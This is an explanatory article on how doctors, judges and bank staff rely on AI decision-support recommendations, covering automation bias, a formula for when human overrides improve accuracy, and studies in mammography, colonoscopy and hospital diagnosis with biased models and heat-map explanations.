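# AI recommendations to doctors, judges and bank staff: why the person who decides needs to understand them

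## How a recommendation becomes a decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a professional a prediction, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use these systems to flag dangerous prescriptions and suspicious scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, and banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) examine in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, is that the person can override the software when it is wrong. They add that in practice people often cannot tell when it is wrong. Much of the case for making these systems understandable rests on the hope that understanding them would help people tell. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and depends on what exactly the professional understands.

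### From data to decision

In a hypothetical loan application, the applicant reports income, debts and employment, and the bank adds a credit record. A model built from past loans turns these inputs into a score, here a 12% chance of default. The software then compares the score with a threshold, say 10%, and recommends refusal if the score is higher. Someone at the bank chose that threshold based on what the bank loses on a bad loan and earns on a good one. The loan officer's screen might show only the word "decline", the score beside the threshold, or the score with a note that a short employment history raised it. The model's output is the same in each case, but an officer who sees only "decline" cannot tell that the score was close to the threshold. The officer then decides, perhaps knowing something that was not in the data, such as that the applicant signed a permanent contract last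 week.

A bail hearing can work in much the same way. A risk assessment, a score that estimates the chance of a future event such as a missed court date, might draw on the defendant's age and past missed court dates. The software sorts the score into a band, and each band carries a recommendation, such as release or release under supervision. The judge reads the recommendation, hears the lawyers and rules. The gap between prediction and decision is wider here than at the bank, because the judge must also decide how much risk justifies holding someone in jail. That is a question of law and judgment, and more data on missed court dates will not settle it.

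A prescription alert is a very ordinary example from hospitals. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated version in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. When the user entered a medicine, a warning could appear about a problem such as an interaction with another drug. The user could then drop the medicine or override the warning by giving a reason. The screen shows no score. The absence of a warning also works as a recommendation, because a busy doctor may well take it to mean that the prescription is safe.

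### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s, when flight computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and described the bias as a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's cues instead of looking for information themselves and thinking it through. It leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it.

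In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events when an automated aid failed to prompt them and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

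The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%, but they still followed it when it was wrong. Their general suspicion of the machine did not help them know when to look at the gauges. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Rejecting the aid because of the errors it caused would therefore have been a mistake on these tasks.

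The same pattern appeared in medicine. In the prescribing experiment, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees worked through nine scenarios, each containing one prescribing error. They missed the error 49.1% of the time without alerts and 77.8% of the time when a faulty system failed to flag it. When the faulty system warned against a safe medicine, they followed the warning in 64.3% of scenarios, although they had a drug reference at hand and had been told to double-check. Radiologists reading mammograms also did much worse when given planted wrong suggestions, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients got drugs they did not need.

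Without the software, 49.1% of the students' scenarios still went wrong, so a doctor who misses an error that the software also missed has not necessarily deferred to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, therefore uses a stricter measure, counting automation bias only where someone first reached the right judgment and then changed it after wrong advice. This measure works only if people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation, but many workplaces show the case and the advice together.

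The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and finds that evidence for it with newer AI tools has accumulated. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an AI-assisted labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The effect of effort is probably the more practical worry for a hospital or a bank, where overriding a recommendation can mean filling in a form. The report's list of remedies includes holding people accountable for their decisions, designing interfaces that slow them down, and running "reliance drills", in which an employer tests whether staff rely on the software too much. It adds that how well such measures work varies a good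 deal with the task and the setting.

The opposite of over-reliance (following wrong advice) is under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people may reject good advice because they overrate their own ability, saw the machine fail once, or cannot see how it works. The medical students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios. Even this rate, small beside the other figures, matters because most alerts are supposed to be correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that any test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone, because otherwise someone who overrides everything would get the best score.

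### What there is to understand, and why anyone would want it

An explanation here means information about which factors produced a particular recommendation, such as the short employment history in the loan example. With this information, the loan officer can check whether the employment history is accurate and whether it should count against this applicant.

A person can know what a system predicts and what information it lacks without knowing the reasons for its recommendation. A judge who sees no reasons behind a score may still know that it estimates the risk of missed court dates, not violence, and that its inputs don't include the job the defence lawyer just mentioned. Knowing how often and where the system is wrong is separate from both. A doctor might know, for example, that a system errs in one case out of ten and that most of the errors concern patients with several illnesses.

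A person can have any of these without the others, and there is no reason to expect them to work equally well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong, and added nothing to accuracy beyond the AI's answer and its confidence. By contrast, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013, but dating from the late 1980s) cites an experiment in which even a rudimentary grasp of how an expert system worked led to dramatic improvement. It also remarks that developers are not likely to advertise their product's weaknesses.

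People most often say that professionals should understand a recommendation so that they can catch errors. A second reason is that professionals can add facts the system lacks, which is different from finding a fault in the model. When a loan officer knows about an applicant's new contract, the model's estimate may be sound for people with that file, but the file is out of date. To use the contract well, the officer has to know that the model did not already count it.

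Someone who is refused a loan or detained can reasonably ask why, and an official who saw only the AI's recommendation to "decline" can't tell them anything more. An explanation of the recommendation may help the official answer, even if it never improves a decision, provided that it is true.

The last reason is that responsibility for a harmful decision can be unclear. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. If she acts on wrong advice from the system, it is hard to say who should be held responsible for the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case from India in which a ration shop that relied on the Aadhaar identity system denied someone food, and no identifiable person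 was effectively responsible. Understanding the recommendation is only part of what would have to change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports an account on which an overseer is effective only if they have the power to intervene, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

Responsibility might also make people more careful, though the evidence is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

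### When the person makes the decision more accurate

It is simple to test whether the person deciding catches errors and adds facts, at least when the decision has only two possible answers, such as lend or refuse, or release or detain. Overriding a recommendation then always either corrects an error or introduces one.

Let the system be right with probability p. Let w be the wrong-override rate, the share of right recommendations that the professional replaces with a wrong decision. Let c be the correction rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the professional overrides with the right decision. Right decisions then come from two places. The professional leaves a share 1 − w of the right recommendations standing, which contributes p(1 − w), and repairs a share c of the wrong ones, which contributes (1 − p)c. So

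joint accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The system alone would score p. Subtracting p leaves a gain of (1 − p)c − pw, which is positive only if the corrections outnumber the wrong overrides.

If a system is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, and a professional wrongly overrides 5% of its 900 correct recommendations, the professional introduces 45 errors. Whether the professional makes up for them depends on how many of the system's 100 wrong recommendations they correct.

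| 1,000 cases, p = 0.9 | Right recommendations left standing | Errors corrected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Professional with w = 5%, c = 30% | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| Professional with w = 5%, c = 60% | 855 | 60 | 915 |

Somebody who catches nearly a third of the machine's mistakes and only rarely spoils its good advice can still do harm on this count. The condition requires c to exceed w times p/(1 − p), which is nine times w when p = 0.9. That multiple rises with the system's accuracy, from four at 80% to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, even a professional who catches every error makes the results worse overall if they wrongly override more than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

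Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same rule in other notation and draw a corollary from it. If a system is 90% accurate, a person who follows it less than 80% of the time can never beat it. In 1,000 cases, that person overrides the system more than 200 times. At most 100 of those overrides can correct an error, so more than 100 must introduce one. They also show that someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so overrides both at the same rate, should expect to fall further below the system's accuracy with each override. Luck can hide this in a small study. If the system is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random, the person still beats the system about 18% of the time.

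In the prescribing experiment, students overrode 8.3% of correct alerts and 35.7% of false ones. At those rates, they would improve on the alerts only if fewer than about 81% of the alerts were correct. The rates would probably change, since people adjust to how good a system seems, but the figure gives a rough idea of how accurate alerts can be before a fairly ordinary level of checking stops helping.

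The combination can also be compared with the professional working alone. If that professional is right with probability h, the software helps them whenever joint accuracy exceeds h. Suppose h is 85%. The professional who catches only 30% of errors then goes from 850 right decisions in 1,000 to 885, and will correctly report that the software helps, although the software alone would have got 900 right. A vendor can therefore accurately advertise an improvement over the professional alone, while a critic can accurately object that the software does better without the professional.

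A person using a decision aid can also do worse than either would alone. Lehner and colleagues give the example of a user who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts the aid's advice half the time, at random, and after rejecting it has too little time left to be right more than 40% of the time. Together they are right 55% of the time. If the user instead accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they are right about 66% of the time, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the aid.

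Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did better where the humans had outperformed the AI to begin with. A combination also succeeded in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked, requirement by requirement, whether a court could rule for a party whose opponent had not responded. People with an AI assistant did better on most requirements than either unassisted people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

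The successes differ from the failures partly in whether the person and the machine make mistakes on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that, under their assumptions, no method of combining two answers by confidence can beat the more accurate of the two parties once their errors are too strongly correlated. In the formula, a doctor who trained on the same textbook cases as the model will have a low c, however conscientious she is. The proof does not cover discussion that produces a new answer.

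### What the formula leaves out

Above all, the formula counts every error as equal. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses some interest, while one that lends to a bad borrower may lose the principal. Wrongly withholding a medicine and prescribing a lethal combination each count as one wrong decision. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) therefore argues for judging the human and the AI together by expected utility, which includes the harm a mistake does. The formula can account for this with one more factor, g, which is the benefit of an average correction divided by the harm of an average wrong override. The person then adds value when (1 − p)cg > pw. The professional in the table who made 30 corrections and 45 wrong overrides breaks even at g = 1.5. If the errors she catches are the dangerous ones, she may be well worth having, even with 15 fewer right decisions than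 the AI alone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the checking of an AI system as signal detection, the task of picking out a signal from noise, and notes that the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions influence how people interpret what they see. If a hospital punishes doctors for missing the AI's errors, they will override more recommendations, both right and wrong, so both c and w will rise. To raise c without raising w, doctors have to get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

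Knowing where the system makes its errors could help here, because p is only an average. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are unusual ones, where the system is right just 60% of the time, and the other 900 contain 840 right recommendations. A professional who accepts the recommendations in the ordinary cases and checks only the unusual ones, with the same w of 5% and c of 30%, ends with 909 right decisions, compared with 885 when the professional checked every case at those rates.

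A comparison of accuracy leaves out the affected person's claims and who is responsible. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of experts who score sleep recordings, found that experts using AI typically did not beat the AI alone on individual events. It still favours keeping the experts, partly because they cope better with unusual cases and partly for accountability. One can accept those reasons and still want to know how much keeping the experts reduces accuracy.

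p, w and c can be measured only if somebody knows the right answer. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have turned up. Researchers therefore often use vignette studies, experiments in which professionals decide written or simulated cases whose right answers are known. The drawback is that participants know their decisions won't hurt anyone.

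## Cancer screening: radiologists and endoscopists working with AI

Screening looks for cancer in people without symptoms, so most of the images a radiologist reads show nothing wrong. In one large Swedish trial, radiologists working without AI found about one cancer for every 200 women screened. Radiologists can miss a cancer or call back a healthy woman for more tests, and software might help with both problems. Screening is easier to study than lending or bail because biopsies and cancer registries later reveal many mistakes.

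### An experiment with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when software gives them a wrong answer. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal result to a strong suspicion of cancer. The category helps determine what happens to the patient next. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

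| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correction rate, in the last column, was more than twice as high for the very experienced radiologists as for the inexperienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The wrong-override rate hardly varied, since each group replaced about a fifth of the right suggestions with a wrong category. Experience therefore seems to have helped radiologists tell wrong suggestions from right ones, rather than just making them more likely to reject any suggestion. But the very experienced group had only five people,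 and even they got most of the misleading cases wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar effect of experience when the AI raised false alarms. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). On scans where the AI flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 ratings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

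The Cologne figures can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads radiologists in a real clinic, because the researchers chose to make 30% of the test suggestions wrong. If they had planted three errors instead of 12, far fewer readings would have gone wrong. The correction rate might also be different in a clinic, but it is hard to tell whether it would be higher or lower. Seeing an error every few images may make radiologists suspicious enough to start checking, whereas they may stop looking for errors if they see only one a month. But the participants also saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the system more than it deserved. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real software errors. And a wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because a radiologist who picks the second-highest category instead of the highest will normally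 still recommend a biopsy.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, made the opposite design choice and used only images that the AI had read correctly, so deferring to it could only help. They showed 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a collapsed lung. In 339 responses, the doctor at first missed a collapsed lung, and in 211 of these the AI's alert led the doctor to order a CT scan. Cırıl and colleagues point out that their study does not test how doctors behave when the AI is wrong.

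In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the AI. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. Because the same people read the same images both times, it is fairly clear that they could see most of these cancers and that something about working with the AI stopped them. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, so the drop is not an estimate of what happens in practice.

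Eye-tracking offered a partial explanation. Readers made slightly fewer fixations per second on the cancers the AI had missed than they did without it (0.44 compared with 0.47). In a different experiment, reported by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms with AI support looked longer at the areas that contained lesions, and their overall accuracy improved by 4% on a standard measure. The software seems to draw readers' attention to the places it marks, helping them find cancers there but making them more likely to miss cancers elsewhere.

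### The Swedish screening trial

The largest test under working conditions is the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled about 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes its method and early results. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two procedures. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first's conclusion.

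In the other procedure, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist read the image without the marks before turning them on. The software also flagged the roughly 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the alarm was obviously false. Radiologists always made the final decision, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

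*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the trial's full results. The detection rates below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews the trial's three main reports, and the numbers of readings come from the early analysis of about 80,000 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
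|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

With AI, the radiologists found more cancers, raised no more false alarms, and did about 44% less reading. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, so they include the cancers that screening missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim.

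Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. In the early analysis, 60 of the cancers in the AI group were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, and treating them exposes women to unnecessary surgery. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three reports measured either such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

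The early analysis also partly shows how radiologists treated the AI's advice. Their instructions favoured calling back all 490 women with the extra flag, but they called back only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Calling back the other 301 would have increased the total number of callbacks by about a third. The radiologists were probably right about most of these women, but any cancer they wrongly dismissed would have been found only later.

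Radiologists also found six cancers among the 30,464 women whom the software had rated as low risk, with scores of 1 to 7. The early analysis could not yet show how many other women with low scores had a visible cancer, which is also needed to calculate a correction rate.

### Why the trial went well and the experiments did not

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared the effects of right and wrong advice, and Taib and colleagues studied cases in which the software misses a cancer. The Swedish trial compared two ways of working, so its result combines the cases in which AI helped with those in which it hurt. As the accuracy formula implies, radiologists can follow most of the wrong advice they get and still do better overall if wrong advice is rare. In the trial, some radiologists reading alone may well have been reassured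 by a low score and missed cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. If so, the cancers found with the AI's help outnumbered those missed in this way.

Wrong advice was certainly much rarer in Sweden than in Cologne, where nearly one suggestion in three was wrong. Even if all 82 interval cancers in the Swedish trial's AI group had occurred in women with scores of 1 to 7, a low score would have been falsely reassuring for only about two women in 1,000. This difference alone could account for most of the gap in overall results, but it doesn't explain what a radiologist does when the software is wrong, which the Swedish trial was not designed to measure.

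The advice also came in a different form. A suggested BI-RADS category is a complete answer, which a tired or unsure radiologist can copy. With a risk score, the radiologist still had to decide which women had cancer, since only about one in 14 of those with a score of 10 did. Radiologists read the image before turning on the marks, so they had looked at all of it at least once. They could also pass difficult cases to a colleague, which someone working alone on a set of test images could not do.

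Lång and colleagues let the AI's scores influence the radiologists. They expected that radiologists who knew a low score rarely means cancer would be slower to raise a false alarm, and that those who saw a score of 10 would be less likely to miss a tumour. Because the rate of false alarms had not changed, they concluded that there seemed to be no harmful automation bias. But a radiologist who relaxes too much over a low score will miss cancers rather than raise false alarms, and the count of interval cancers published three years later is better evidence of whether that happened.

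The readers' knowledge of the system may also have mattered. The Swedish radiologists worked with a score defined by frequency. Each step on the scale was meant to hold about a tenth of all mammograms, and cancer was much more common at the top. The Cologne radiologists had only their experience of the first ten suggestions to go on, and that experience was misleading. Even short training can give readers better information, including where a system goes wrong. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers watched a ten-minute video about the AI and then went through 100 cases that showed both its decision and whether there was really a cancer.

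The British experiment hints that even a number next to a mark can help. On the images where the AI raised a false alarm, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software had placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps they took the low scores to mean that the suspicious spot was probably nothing, but the experiment did not test this because it had no version without the scores.

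None of these studies compared readers who knew a lot about the system with readers who knew little while keeping everything else the same. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists how confident the software is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but the Cologne experiment didn't test them. Its interface already included a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image), and the radiologists still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

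### Automation bias and anchoring

Wrong advice may also sway a doctor only partly. Psychologists call it anchoring when a first number pulls a person's later estimate towards it, even if the person doesn't adopt that number. In March 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions* tried to measure this pull separately from automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

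The percentage matters because a laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In its strict count of automation bias, the study treated an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%. It defined anchoring as any systematic shift towards the AI's number. Suppose the truth is 60%, and an expert first estimates 62%, then settles on 51% after the AI predicts 40%. The AI has made the estimate worse, but 51% is still above 25%, so this doesn't count as automation bias. If the truth is 32%, the first estimate 30% and the AI's prediction 10%, moving halfway towards the AI's number gives 20%, and the laboratory may wrongly reject the sample.

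The experts compromised roughly halfway. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the two weights were almost equal. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one, and in 29 an expert switched from a wrong judgment to the AI's correct one. The harmful switches were not more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without time pressure.

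By this count, following the AI across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. Even so, the average error in the estimates fell with AI, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Averaging two imperfect estimates often cancels out part of the error in each, so much anchoring is a sensible use of advice. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its prediction was worse than their own, although not as far.

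The 7% figure is much lower than the error rates in Cologne, but the two are hard to compare. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Some of it may also be ordinary inconsistency. When people estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, their answers sometimes fall on different sides of a cutoff even without AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task without it. The study also did not fully separate the two biases, because it used a single measure of reliance on the AI to examine how experience and confidence affected both. On that measure, more experienced experts relied on the AI less, which fits the mammography results.

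### What happens to skill

The doctors discussed so far had learned to do their job without AI. If working with AI makes them worse at it, they will have less to contribute when the software fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists are commonly judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems mark possible growths on the live video.

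Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, the centres did some colonoscopies with AI and some without it, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

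The main objection is that the study was observational. The two periods involved different patients, and Zhou points out that it is unclear whether all of those in the later period were included by random assignment. The study also lacked information on how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of their examination. If they were busier in the later period, they might have found fewer adenomas for that reason rather than because of AI.

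Men made up 38% of the patients before AI and 45% after. Because men are more likely to have adenomas, this difference between the groups should have slightly raised the detection rate, which instead fell. It is also unclear how much the fall mattered for patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and the endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

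Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so the endoscopists may have kept the skill but lost some of the habit of searching because they had got used to AI helping them. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. If this carried over to examinations without AI, it could explain the fall, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

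Later evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists for three years, covering more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already had a detection rate of at least 25% got better, and the others stayed about the same. But the study took place at a single hospital, and its team included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill.

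*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, takes a less favorable view of the Japanese data. Endoscopists working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, mostly unimportant growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a difference this large raises the question of whether the two groups of patients were comparable.

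Most of the evidence still favours AI when it is switched on. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals that also found an improvement, whatever the endoscopist's skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if the doctors who worked without AI in the trials had already got used to it, some of the apparent benefit could come from their having become worse without it. Zhou considers this hard to establish without checking each trial's design.

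Lost skill lowers the correction rate because an endoscopist has to find an adenoma unaided whenever the software fails to mark it. Suppose 1,000 patients have an adenoma and the software marks it in 900 of them. The endoscopist accepts all of those marks and finds 60 of the other 100, for a total of 960. If the endoscopist's ability drops by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland, they find 48 of the 100, and the total drops to 948. A hospital that tracks only the total would barely notice. But the correction rate has fallen from 60% to 48%, and if the software were down, the endoscopist would find 480 of the 1,000 adenomas instead of 600, assuming the same rates held for all patients.

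A decline in unaided skill is a different problem from the one in the British mammography experiment. Readers in that experiment found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. Better training or a better interface might close some of that gap. If the readers' unaided skill declined, the 71% would fall too, and no interface could restore it.

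The Swedish trial can't settle whether this happens to radiologists. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they kept practising without AI. A radiologist who reads every mammogram with a risk score beside it, and perhaps learned to read them that way, doesn't get that practice. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using the method. Lång and colleagues warned in their first report that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time.

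## Hospital clinicians given a biased model and its explanations

Every radiologist in the Cologne experiment saw a heatmap, so the results could not show whether heatmaps helped. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave explanations to only half of their participants. US regulators had called for explanations to limit the harm from faulty models, but it was unclear whether explanations did so.

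### The experiment

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online vignette study. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Participants read about the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged separately how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, as a cause, because a patient could have more than one.

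According to The Hospitalist, participants first worked through two vignettes without AI as a baseline, then six with AI, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. The scores came from a standard model in three of the AI vignettes and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. Participants did not know which model they were seeing. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the scores and 226 to see explanations as well.

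The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three kinds of bias, and each participant encountered one. One model gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray, much as a real model might learn to respond to the way one hospital processes its images. The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Whenever a score was above 50, participants in the explanation group saw a heat map on the X-ray, with colours marking the areas that most affected the score.

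University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the biased cases, a patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained the model behind the "pneumonia" score to predict age, and it responded to signs of age such as low bone density, so the heat map highlighted bones and other areas outside the lungs, which are irrelevant to diagnosing a lung infection. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice the problem and stop relying on the model.

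### What the explanations changed

Without AI, participants made the right judgement 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

| What participants saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
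| Biased model, scores and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not. The interval for that difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A gain of 7.2 points would make up nearly two-thirds of the damage, so the experiment doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. But they fairly clearly did not fully undo the harm, since even the favourable end of the interval for participants given the biased model with heat maps is almost five points below baseline. Heat maps also made a similar difference when the model was sound (1.5 points), which one would not expect if their main effect was to expose bad advice.

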